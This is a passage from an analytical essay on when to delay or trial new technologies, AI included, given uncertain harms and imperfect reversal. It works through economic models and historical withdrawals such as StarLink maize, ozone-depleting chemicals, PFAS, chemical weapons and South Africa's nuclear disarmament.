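| 0.1 | Year 6 | 78% | Year 22 |

Raising the chance that a sector can reverse adoption from zero to 50 per cent has almost no effect on adoption at year 20, but raising it from 75 to 90 per cent increases adoption from about a fifth of sectors to nearly four fifths. Adoption depends on the chance that reversal fails, which the second change cuts by more than half, from 25 to 10 per cent. Even when nine sectors in ten could reverse adoption, the planner should wait six years before starting and take another sixteen to finish. The case for waiting therefore weakens as reversal becomes more reliable, but much of it remains until reversal is close to certain.

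Private firms would switch sooner than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that does great harm to everyone else. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman consider is to let low-damage sectors choose freely and keep the most dangerous ones from switching until a set date. This is in effect a pause for some uses, and they prove that it improves on leaving firms alone if it is well chosen.

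### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harm is discovered only through use. His model has two periods, and the planner chooses what share of potential users adopt the technology in the first. If the technology is harmful, the chance that anyone finds out before the second period equals that share.

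Gans then compares this with learning without use, which he calls "lab learning". In both cases, he asks whether the prospect of learning should speed up or slow down first-period adoption. A planner is optimistic if they would adopt on present evidence and pessimistic if they would not.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
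| Learning without use | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The case for waiting to learn appears only in the right-hand column, and only for a planner who would otherwise go ahead. This is the planner Arrow, Fisher and Henry wanted to correct. In the bottom left cell, learning has no effect because the planner will get the news anyway and can act on it whether or not people are already using the technology.

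Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. A unit received in the second period is worth 0.9 today. If nobody will learn anything, the planner should adopt when the probability of harm is below 25 per cent, because the benefit of 1 then exceeds the expected damage.

With learning by use and reversible adoption, the limit rises to about 39 per cent. If the probability of harm is 30 per cent, for instance, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 70 per cent chance that the technology proves harmless and brings another 1 in the second period, and that chance is worth 0.63 today. If the technology proves harmful, the planner withdraws it. The planner therefore accepts the expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is harmful.

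When harm is discovered through use and adoption is irreversible, the planner should let everyone adopt only if the probability of harm is at most about 15 per cent. Above that, the planner should let some users adopt and hold the rest back, because each extra user makes any harm more likely to be discovered but cannot give up the technology if it is. The best share of users is about two thirds at 20 per cent and half at 25 per cent. Above about 29 per cent, the planner should not adopt at all.

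The limits are different if testing is sure to reveal any harm by the second period, even without use. The planner should then adopt at once up to 25 per cent when adoption is reversible and up to 15 per cent when it is not. Above 15 per cent in the irreversible case, the planner should wait for the test results before allowing any use, since users would add nothing to them.

These limits come from solving the model directly, because two formulas in the January 2024 draft do not follow from it. One has a wrong sign, which would put the limit for reversible adoption at 61 per cent instead of 39. The other, for the highest probability at which partial adoption is worthwhile, omits the comparison with no adoption and would give 33 per cent instead of 29.

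*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal Economic Policy, says that learning by use leaves "no reason to delay". That is true when adoption is reversible, but when it is irreversible, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 20 per cent should still hold back a third of users. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) starts from the view that AI's consequences are likely to be hard to reverse, and he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His position fits the irreversible case better than the reversible one, where under his model everyone should adopt at once.

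Gans also finds that learning by use and measures that reduce the harm, such as spending on cybersecurity or on help for people who lose their jobs, can be substitutes. Such measures make early adoption safer, but people also gain less from discovering a harm that would do little damage anyway. With reversible adoption and a 25 per cent probability of harm, the information from full adoption is worth 0.675 in the example above, but only 0.225 if a countermeasure halves the damage.

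A society that expects to be able to limit the damage has less need to adopt a technology just to learn about it. But countermeasures also raise the expected direct benefit of the first period, in this case from 0 to 0.5. The total return to early adoption therefore rises slightly, from 0.675 to 0.725, so countermeasures are not a reason to adopt more slowly. If society can learn about a technology without using it, and adoption is irreversible, countermeasures instead weaken the reason to wait for news, which justifies more early adoption.

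### An older dispute about wild land

Environmental economists had a similar argument in the 1980s. In *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (1984), A. M. Freeman criticised Arrow and Fisher's result. He denied that quasi-option value always favours preservation, and he pointed out that their argument changes if people have to develop some of the land to learn the effects of development. J. R. Miller and F. Lad independently made the second point the same year.

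Fisher and Hanemann replied in a 1985 working paper, *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*. On the first point, they argued that Freeman had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preserving the land. Learning can have positive value and still be worth less than what people give up to get it, as happens in the worked example when the benefit during the wait is above 20.

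Fisher and Hanemann conceded that if only development can reveal its consequences, the case for some development is stronger. But they asked whether development is the only way to get the information, and how much development it takes. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil. In most preservation decisions, however, they thought the uncertainty concerned environmental costs or the benefits of leaving land alone, which research can reveal without any development.

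The same distinction helps with technologies. Usually only a launch can show how much money a product will make, though some of its harms will show up in tests. A developer who says that release is the only way to learn may be right about demand, but tests could still reveal toxicity beforehand.

The second question, how much development it takes, matters just as much. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Take the OECD chapter's forest, where preservation brings a total of either 320 or 60 and conversion brings 140, and suppose the two cases are equally likely. An owner who preserves everything and learns nothing expects 190. If clearing 1 per cent of the land reveals which case holds, the owner can clear that much, decide about the rest later and expect about 229. Freeman's assumption is a reason not to leave the forest entirely untouched, but in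 this example it also supports leaving 99 per cent of it alone until the owner learns which case holds.

Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, study the more plausible case in which a larger trial is more likely to be informative. In their model, some information may arrive just by waiting, and developing part of the land makes it more likely to arrive. They define the "testing value" as what a decision maker gains from the information development provides, beyond what waiting alone would provide.

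The testing value can favour either development or preservation, depending on how much it costs to preserve the land for the time being. When preservation costs little, the owner would otherwise have left all the land untouched, so the chance to learn from a partial trial is a reason to develop some of it. When preservation is costly, the owner would otherwise have developed all of it, so that chance is a reason to keep some back.

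Suppose a piece of land is equally likely to be worth preserving or not. Preserving all of it later brings a gain of 1 if it is worth preserving and a loss of more than 1 if it isn't, so an owner who learns nothing will develop it. The owner has a 50 per cent chance of learning which is true without developing any land, and that chance rises in proportion to the area developed, reaching certainty if all of it is developed. If preserving the whole area now costs 0.1, an owner who can learn only by waiting preserves all of it, while one who can also learn by developing part of it preserves 80 per cent. If it costs 0.3, the first owner develops everything and the second preserves 40 per cent.

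The effect of a technology trial depends on what would have happened without it. A limited release is a step towards general use if the technology would otherwise have been held back, but a restraint if it would otherwise have been released to everyone. People who disagree about whether trials are cautious or reckless may be disagreeing about what would happen without them.

### When a small trial is worth running

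A small trial is most attractive when the developer can learn nearly as much from it as from a general release and can undo it much more easily. Suppose that nobody could reverse a general release in the original worked example. A trial during the waiting period causes a net loss of 2, including any harm or benefit to the participants, and the developer can end it at will. If the technology is harmful, the trial reveals this 90 per cent of the time. The developer then releases the technology unless the trial has revealed harm.

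The trial is worth 36, compared with 25 for releasing at once and 20 for waiting without learning anything. The harmless case contributes 40, as before, harm that the trial misses subtracts 2 on average, and the trial itself subtracts another 2.

A trial is better than an irreversible release only if its chance of revealing the harm is large enough to make up for its cost and the benefit lost in the meantime. With these figures, that chance must be above 35 per cent. A trial is better than waiting only if it reveals harm that would not have come to light anyway. If laboratory tests alone would reveal the harm 90 per cent of the time, waiting for them is worth 38, and adding a trial is worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by more than 10 percentage points. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) derives a similar rule for companies deciding whether to install AI systems: a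 pilot is better than waiting only if the know-how it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone does not justify one.

Running a trial can also be too cautious. If the developer could reverse a general release at a cost of 10, releasing at once would be worth 43, compared with 38 for a trial that costs 2 and never misses a harm. The trial is better only if the reversal cost exceeds 35. This threshold is higher than the break-even reversal cost of 25 because the trial itself costs 2.

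Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this choice in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can release an algorithm to everyone or first try it on a limited group (beta testing), and can withdraw it afterwards in either case. In the model, it is best to release to everyone if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm on present evidence. Otherwise it is best to run a trial, which should be larger the more its information is worth compared with the harm it may do.

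In this model, a developer who bears only part of the harm will choose a larger trial than a regulator would, and will release some algorithms to everyone that a regulator would test first. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that regulators decide which algorithms need a trial and use the results to approve or withdraw them. They point out that more than 50 financial regulators already run "sandboxes", where firms try out products on a limited number of customers. They also cite Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which the AI company Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model before any wider release.

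Their result that some trial is always worthwhile when a full release looks too risky rests on two assumptions. The first is that a trial has no fixed cost. They acknowledge that if it had one, leaving some algorithms both untested and unreleased would be best. The second is that the first few users are the most informative. In one version of their formula, the chance that a trial reveals what there is to know rises with the square root of the number of users, so a trial with a tenth of the users needed for certainty has a 32 per cent chance. If the chance rose with the square instead, the same trial would have a 1 per cent chance.

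How quickly a trial reveals a harm depends on the kind of harm. If the technology injures one user in ten thousand, a trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10 per cent chance of including at least one injury, but a trial with 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance. Detecting such an injury requires a larger trial, or a longer one if the injury takes years to develop.

Adding more scattered users to a trial may not reveal a harm that arises from how people affect one another. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems innocuous in the short term but has broader effects on behaviour once a company deploys it. Guerreiro and colleagues mention political polarisation. A few thousand people with a new news feed will not polarise an electorate, however closely researchers watch them. A trial may still work if it covers everyone in one town or industry, so that participants affect each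 other as they would after a general release. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly propose further research on adopting a technology in a few sectors first. But some harms, such as damage to a national election or a financial system, may appear only when nearly everyone has the technology.

A trial of such a technology can do damage beyond its cost, because people may be reassured when it finds nothing. Suppose the probability of harm is 40 per cent and the developer believes the trial would find any harm 90 per cent of the time. If the trial finds nothing, the developer will lower the probability to about 6 per cent and release the technology, expecting to gain about 41. But if the harm appears only at full scale, the trial could not have found it. The probability is then still 40 per cent and releasing has an expected value of −10, so without the trial the developer would have held the technology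 back.

If harm appears only at full scale and general release is reversible, the developer must choose between releasing to everyone and never finding out. In Gans's model, release is the better choice up to the 39 per cent limit. The limit assumes that reversal still works after everyone has adopted the technology, which is when withdrawal is often hardest.

If general release is irreversible and only general use reveals the harm, the developer learns of it too late to act. Neither waiting nor a trial then has any quasi-option value, and the developer must rely on the conventional comparison of expected benefits and costs, which in Gans's example gives a limit of 25 per cent. Waiting regains its value only if the harm might be discovered by other means, such as a simulation that reproduces the effects of general use. A developer who wants to wait for this reason needs to say what research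 will take place in the meantime and how likely it is to succeed.

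## How completely have released technologies been withdrawn?

The worked example treats reversal as a single event with a cost, k, and a chance of success, s. Real withdrawals take years and usually leave behind copies, know-how or damage. Copies are items or material that the withdrawal missed, such as weapons in a hidden store or grain already mixed with other grain. Know-how is the ability to make more. Damage is harm that withdrawal can no longer prevent, because it has already happened or because what people have already put into the environment will keep causing it.

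Surviving copies can keep doing harm, so they reduce s. Know-how also reduces s if somebody uses it to bring the technology back, though perhaps only decades later. Damage belongs in k because it occurs even when a withdrawal removes every copy.

The cases below are a maize variety, two groups of industrial chemicals and two kinds of weapon, chosen because governments or inspectors kept good records of them. They cannot be used to estimate a general success rate, because a withdrawal that failed while nobody was measuring would have left few records.

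### StarLink maize

StarLink was a genetically modified maize that Aventis sold in the United States. It contained a bacterial gene for Cry9C, a protein that kills insect pests. Regulators suspected that Cry9C might cause allergies in people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registered StarLink in 1998 on condition that all the grain went to animal feed or industrial uses, according to an announcement carried by SeedQuest (2007). According to an EPA document from the period, the agency's scientific advisers concluded in February 2000 that they could not tell from the available data whether Cry9C was an allergen. That September, StarLink DNA was found in taco shells.

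The supply of StarLink maize stopped within weeks, but the grain already harvested was harder to withdraw. Aventis (2000) announced on 29 September that it would not sell StarLink the next year, and it cancelled the registration on 12 October. Farmers had planted about 250,000 acres of StarLink in 1999, and by January 2001 people, animals and factories had used about 70 per cent of that year's US maize. Aventis and the US agriculture department arranged to pay farmers 25 cents a bushel above the market price for unsold grain from the 2000 harvest if they sent it to non-food uses. But most of the StarLink that farmers had already sold was mixed with other maize, according to *StarLink's Impacts on the Farm Economy*, an analysis by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy.

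Mixing spread the protein much further than the crop. StarLink covered about 0.5 per cent of US maize acreage in 2000, according to a bulletin from CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's agriculture college. Yet about 9 per cent of the first 118,000 samples the agriculture department tested contained traces, CBS News reported in *How Much StarLink?* The department tested at farms' request, so these samples may not represent the whole crop.

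Traces of StarLink almost disappeared over the next few years. EPA (2007) put the intake of Cry9C at no more than 57 micrograms per person per day in 2000 and estimated a high-end intake of 0.007 micrograms in 2006, a fall of more than 99.9 per cent. By then, mills and other buyers had run more than 4 million tests on 4 billion bushels. The last verified positive at a US mill was in 2003. EPA (2008) concluded that further testing of yellow maize at mills would not improve public health protection, and the testing programme ended in 2010. StarLink was later reported in Saudi Arabia, but CTAHR advises caution about those reports, partly because soil naturally contains some Cry9C.

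The recall therefore removed nearly all the copies, but it could not recover what people had already eaten. It was also expensive. In *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare*, Carter and Smith (2007) compared maize prices with those of a close substitute and found that the contamination cut US maize prices by 6.8 per cent for at least a year.

Over two seasons at the 2000 acreage, StarLink's benefit was roughly 0.1 per cent of the value of one year's US maize crop, on the generous assumption that it made the crop on its own acres worth 10 per cent more. Growers lost about 68 times as much. By the break-even rule, growers as a group should have accepted the release only if the chance of a recall was below about 1.5 per cent. The loss to society was smaller than the loss to growers, because livestock farmers and other buyers paid less for their maize. But the price figure excludes what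 food companies spent on recalling hundreds of products.

StarLink also differs from the worked example, in which the developer pays for reversal only if the technology is harmful. Nobody ever established that StarLink was harmful. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that they were allergic to Cry9C. Aventis and the growers bore the cost because regulators and customers would not accept the risk. When suspicion alone can force a recall, the probability p to use with k is the chance of a recall, which may be much higher than the chance of harm.

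### Ozone-depleting substances

Any harm from StarLink stopped when people stopped eating the protein, but the chemicals that thin the ozone layer keep doing so for decades after they leave the factory. They include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts these chemicals, in 1987.

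The withdrawal of ozone-depleting substances from production is close to complete. Meg Seki, head of the Montreal Protocol's secretariat, told the parties in November 2026 that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of these substances. The atmosphere is responding much more slowly. Emissions fell steeply from the late 1980s, but the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere began to decline only around 2000. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

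In *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), its latest assessment published in full, the UN's scientific panel expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty. The core report of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year and may revise these dates. Weather obscures the trend from year to year. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because of an unusually strong polar vortex, though NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, still expects recovery later this century. Without the decline in chlorine and bromine since 2000, the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

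The delay is mostly due to how slowly CFCs break down. CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for more than 100 years on average, so about two thirds or more of the CFC-12 released in 1987 is still there today. Banned chemicals also remain in building insulation and landfills, as Axios noted in *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025), and leak out as the materials decay.

Some producers also cheated. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Factories in northeastern China were the main source, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023), and emissions fell considerably after 2018. The episode shows that know-how and demand had outlived the phase-out, and that suppression can recover from a failure if someone is measuring emissions. The recovery may be incomplete, though. Scientists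 traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to a source region, but the 2022 assessment found the uncertainties too large to determine whether all of these emissions had stopped. It also lists unexplained emissions of several other ozone-depleting gases, and gaps in regional monitoring make the sources hard to find. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on a package that included measures against illegal trade.

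A legal exemption may now matter more than the illegal production. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals), because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that feedstock leaks are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these leaks and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

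There is no single figure for k. One component is spending through the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply. The parties gave it $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over, so governments are still paying for the withdrawal 40 years after they agreed on it. Another component is harm from the substitutes. Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with chemicals that damage ozone less and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which hardly affect ozone but include some powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to agree to phase down HFCs too. Withdrawing CFCs was still well worth it for the climate as well as for ozone, because CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. The 2022 assessment estimates that the withdrawal will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with an extreme scenario in which use had kept growing by about 3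 per cent a year.

### PFAS and damage that outlasts production

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that manufacturers use in waterproof fabrics, non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds make them useful and keep most of them from breaking down in nature. In 2000 the American company 3M announced that it would stop making one of them, PFOS, and had largely done so by the end of 2002.

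Between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018, the average level of PFOS in Americans' blood fell by more than 85 per cent, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Once exposure stops, people excrete half of the PFOS in their bodies about every five years, but no comparable process removes it from soil and water. Ian Cousins and colleagues argued in 2022 that PFAS pollution is poorly reversible on a global scale. They pointed out that rain in places as remote as Antarctica contained certain PFAS at levels above US health advisories for drinking water. Water companies can filter the chemicals out, but they have to keep doing it. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay US public water systems at least $10.3 billion over 13 years, which covers only part of the cost in one country.

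Counting lasting damage in k can change the decision in the worked example. Suppose that on the day of withdrawal a technology is doing damage worth d a year, and that this damage then fades at a yearly rate f. With a discount rate r, its present value is

d / (r + f)

Let d be 1 and r be 4 per cent, and add the result to the reversal cost of 10 used earlier. Reversal is otherwise certain to work, and leaving the technology in place still causes a total loss of 100. The break-even reversal cost is 25.

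| How the damage fades | Lasting damage | Total k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half every five years, like PFOS in blood | 5.6 | 15.6 | Release |
| By 1 per cent a year, like CFC-12 in air | 20 | 30 | Wait |
| Never | 25 | 35 | Wait |

Release stops being the better choice once the damage fades more slowly than about 2.7 per cent a year. Below that rate, it makes little difference whether the damage lasts for a century or for ever, because discounting greatly reduces the weight of distant harm. The discount rate matters more. At 8 per cent, even permanent damage would add only 12.5 to k, and release would be better in all three rows. Two analysts who agree on the facts about a persistent chemical can therefore disagree about releasing it because they use different discount rates.

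### Chemical weapons

Unlike chemicals that have spread through air and water, weapons in guarded government stores can in principle all be withdrawn. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production and possession of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy what they have. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its stockpile. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, confirmed that all stockpiles declared by members had been irreversibly destroyed. Inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

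Destroying the declared chemical weapons took far longer than governments had planned. The convention allowed ten years, with a possible extension of five, and the work took 26. The US effort began before the treaty and lasted more than 30 years, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Press accounts put its cost at about $40 billion, or more than $1 million a tonne. Building a plant that can safely take apart a rocket full of nerve agent is expensive, and people living near the depots objected to burning the contents. After the last munition was destroyed, the OPCW still had to monitor the closure of the final two American plants and the disposal of their waste (OPCW 2023).

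A delay like this adds less to k than a delay in withdrawing CFCs, because a weapon in a bunker does no damage unless it leaks or someone steals or uses it, whereas CFCs do damage every day they stay in the air. The delay mainly adds the expense of guarding the stockpile, plus a small chance of disaster each year.

The OPCW's statement covers only declared stockpiles. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention. The OPCW and many governments have accused Russia and Syria, which are members, of keeping secret stocks and using them. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but in 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later,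 someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

Nobody knows how large the undeclared stocks of chemical weapons are, so nobody knows what share of the total governments have destroyed. If hidden stocks made up 1 per cent of the original total, they would come to about 730 tonnes. The religious group Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a few litres of impure sarin that it had made itself, which shows that the know-how also exists outside governments. For these reasons the treaty relies on continuing inspection as well as destruction. The OPCW opened a new chemistry and technology centre in May 2023, two months before the last declared munition was destroyed.

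### South Africa and the decay of know-how

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six complete devices and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled in 1990. Technicians took them apart, officials destroyed the design documents, and in 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars it from having such weapons. De Klerk revealed the programme publicly only in 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then examined the sites and compared records of uranium production with the remaining stock. They found no sign that South Africa had kept a weapon.

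South Africa's dismantling of its nuclear weapons was the quickest complete removal of copies among the cases here. The government owned all the devices, knew where they were and wanted them gone. But it kept the highly enriched uranium, which is the hardest part of such a weapon to obtain, and later used some to make medical isotopes. The people who had run the programme also kept what they knew. In the 2000s, two engineers from a firm that had supplied South Africa's enrichment programme pleaded guilty to helping build equipment for Libya's.

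The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, contrary to the common view that knowledge of how to build them is permanent. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people learn through practice or from someone who already has it. From interviews with American weapons designers, they concluded that design depends heavily on judgement. Computer models only approximate what happens in an explosion, so designers learn over years, partly from tests, which results to trust. If a whole generation stopped designing weapons, that judgement would be lost when the existing designers died. Anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent part of it, even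 if they had the old documents.

Their historical evidence is that copying the bomb proved difficult even with a great deal of help. The Manhattan Project took about three years from 1942. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 and tested its copy in 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, where the first bombs were designed and built, yet after deciding in January 1947 to build its own bomb, it needed more than five years to test one. If all the necessary knowledge had been explicit, these programmes should have been much faster than the original. The comparison is imperfect, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes years even with good instructions.

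A later case supports the argument more directly. When the United States began refurbishing its W76 warheads in the 2000s, it needed a classified material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had left. Relearning it delayed the project by at least a year, even though the organisation was well funded and had intended to keep the knowledge. The United States did eventually make Fogbank again, so it lost only time and money.

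Several objections limit this argument. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design within about three years. The physicists never had to build anything, as MacKenzie and Spinardi noted in discussing the experiment, but it suggests that the design judgement MacKenzie and Spinardi described may matter more for advanced weapons than for crude ones. South Africa used the simplest design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, and the United States was confident enough in a bomb of that kind to drop it on Hiroshima without a full test. The need for tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier for a country that has kept its enriched uranium. Anyone starting again would also have much better computers and would know from the start that a bomb can be built.

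The objection most relevant to other technologies is that tacit knowledge fades when nobody practises it, and nine countries still have nuclear weapons and the staff to maintain them. South African designers may have lost their skills, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya centrifuges and documents describing a warhead. MacKenzie and Spinardi were describing what would happen if everyone gave up the weapons, and one country giving them up while others keep them does little to make the knowledge fade.

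Even slow decay of know-how would be valuable if it were general. Suppose that after a complete withdrawal there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody brings the technology back. The chance of a return is then 45 per cent over 30 years, and a return is practically certain in the long run. If the yearly chance instead halves every ten years as skills disappear, the chance of a return is 23 per cent over 30 years and never rises above about 26 per cent. These figures are invented, but the contrast holds generally. If know-how is permanent, withdrawal only postpones the harm, and s measures the delay. If know-how decays fast enough, a withdrawal that lasts a generation has a good chance of being permanent.

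### What the cases say about k, s and delay

The table puts the cases in the terms of the worked example as far as the figures allow.

| | Delay | Known part of k | Evidence on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarLink | 3 years to the last verified positive test | 6.8% off US maize prices for at least a year | Estimated intake down by more than 99.9% |
| Ozone-depleting substances | Until about 2066 over the Antarctic | $695 million in aid for 2027–2029, plus decades of ozone loss | 99.5% phased out, with illegal production found and curbed |
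| PFOS | 2 years for 3M's production, no end date for soil and water | At least $10.3 billion from one settlement | Down by more than 85% in Americans' blood |
| Chemical weapons | 26 years | About $40 billion in the United States | All declared stocks destroyed, hidden stocks unknown |
| South African nuclear weapons | Under 2 years | No reliable figure | All six devices dismantled, uranium and know-how kept |

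The percentages in the last column are shares removed, whereas s is a probability. The two are interchangeable only when harm is proportional to the amount that remains. If a recall removes 99 per cent of a toxin and the remaining 1 per cent does 1 per cent of the harm, the expected loss is the same as for a recall that works completely 99 times in 100. Harm from CFCs is roughly proportional in this way, and what remains of an allergen may do no harm at all if the dose is low enough. But a government that dismantled five of its six warheads would remove 83 per cent of them and leave most of the danger, because the remaining one could destroy a city. The problem is worse for an organism that spreads by itself, because the survivors can replace everything that the withdrawal removed.

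A handful of cases also cannot show that reversal is reliable enough to make release the better choice. In the worked example, with a loss of 100, an attempt cost of 10 and no delay, the success rate had to exceed 85 per cent. Even if these five withdrawals were a random sample and had all succeeded outright, which is more than the record supports, they would not establish such a rate, because a method that works only 55 per cent of the time would produce five successes in a row about one time in 20.

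## Can countermeasures do the work of a recall?

A countermeasure reduces the harm a technology does but, unlike a recall, leaves the technology in circulation. Water companies, for example, filter PFAS out of drinking water while the chemicals stay in the rivers. A countermeasure works only while somebody maintains it, and it protects only the people it reaches, so a city's filters do nothing for a household with its own well. If the harm comes from something that can adapt, such as a virus or a thief, the countermeasure may also prompt changes that make it less effective. But people can keep using the technology, whereas a recall removes its benefits along with its harm.

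### The price of a permanent defence

In the worked example, a countermeasure replaces the single cost of a recall, k, with a yearly bill and some remaining harm. If a defence stops a share e of the harm and costs c a year for ever, the total loss in the harmful case is

c/r + (1 − e)L

where r is the discount rate. As before, release is better than waiting only if this total is below 25.

Suppose a recall would cost 20 and always work, while a defence would cost 1 a year and stop 90 per cent of the harm. The discount rate is 4 per cent.

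| Response if the technology proves harmful | Cost | Remaining harm | Total loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recall | 20 | 0 | 20 | Release, by 1 |
| Defence at 1 a year for ever | 25 | 10 | 35 | Wait, by 2 |
| The same, with costs rising 2 per cent a year | 50 | 10 | 60 | Wait, by 7 |
| Defence at 1 a year for ten years | 8 | 10 | 18 | Release, by 1.4 |

The permanent defence costs a twentieth as much each year as the recall would cost in total, but after about 40 years the present value of its costs exceeds the cost of the recall, and some harm still gets through. If attackers or pests adapt and defenders have to spend 2 per cent more each year, the present value of the permanent defence doubles. A temporary defence can be worth its cost if people will soon abandon the technology.

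Even a free defence would have to stop more than 75 per cent of the harm to make release the better choice. A defence that works perfectly for 70 per cent of people and never reaches the rest would not be enough.

The comparison can go the other way if the harmful technology is also useful. Suppose L consists of 150 in harm minus 50 in benefits. The permanent defence leaves 15 of the harm, keeps all the benefits and costs 25, so the technology is worth 10 even in the harmful case. The developer would then release it whatever the news, so it has no reason to wait. This is an extreme case of Gans's point that people gain less from discovering a harm they can limit.

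### Gene drives that undo gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that can pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring, while an ordinary gene passes to about half, so a drive can spread through a wild population even if it harms its carriers. The usual design carries the instructions for CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing system in which a guide RNA leads an enzyme, Cas9, to a chosen stretch of DNA. When an insect inherits the drive from one parent, Cas9 cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into that chromosome.

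Researchers hope to use gene drives to shrink mosquito populations or to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to *Considerations for Postrelease Environmental Safety Monitoring of Gene Drive-Modified Mosquitoes* (2026), so waiting could mean losing a very large benefit. But nobody could collect the mosquitoes after releasing them, and the main hope of reversal is to release another modified insect.

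In *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (2014), Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues proposed a "reversal drive" that would overwrite the changes made by an earlier drive. A third drive could then restore the original sequence, leaving behind only the guide RNAs and the Cas9 gene.

Vella, Gunning and colleagues modelled such proposals mathematically in *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives* (2017). They let a drive spread for eight generations, until it made up more than 20 per cent of the copies of its target gene, then added one of three countermeasures.

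| Countermeasure | What it overwrites | Usual effect on the drive | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant gene | Nothing | Becomes rare but persists | A mix of drive, wild-type and resistant genes |
| Reversal drive | The drive | Persists, sometimes at very low levels | A mix of drive, wild-type and reversal genes |
| Immunizing reversal drive | The drive and the wild type | Disappears | Cas9 throughout the population |

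The reversal drive often fails because each of the three types beats one of the others, as in rock, paper, scissors. The original drive overwrites the wild type, the reversal drive overwrites the original drive, and the wild type outbreeds the reversal drive because the reversal drive burdens its carriers. The population can therefore settle into a mix in which the original drive never dies out.

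A bigger release of the reversal drive did not always help. When Vella and colleagues released as many insects as the population already contained, the mix of genes went almost straight to equilibrium and the original drive persisted. A release a tenth of that size let the original drive become more common at first, but it then fell so low that a small population might have lost it by chance. Only a much larger release would probably have eliminated it at once. Spending more on reversal therefore does not always raise the success probability s.

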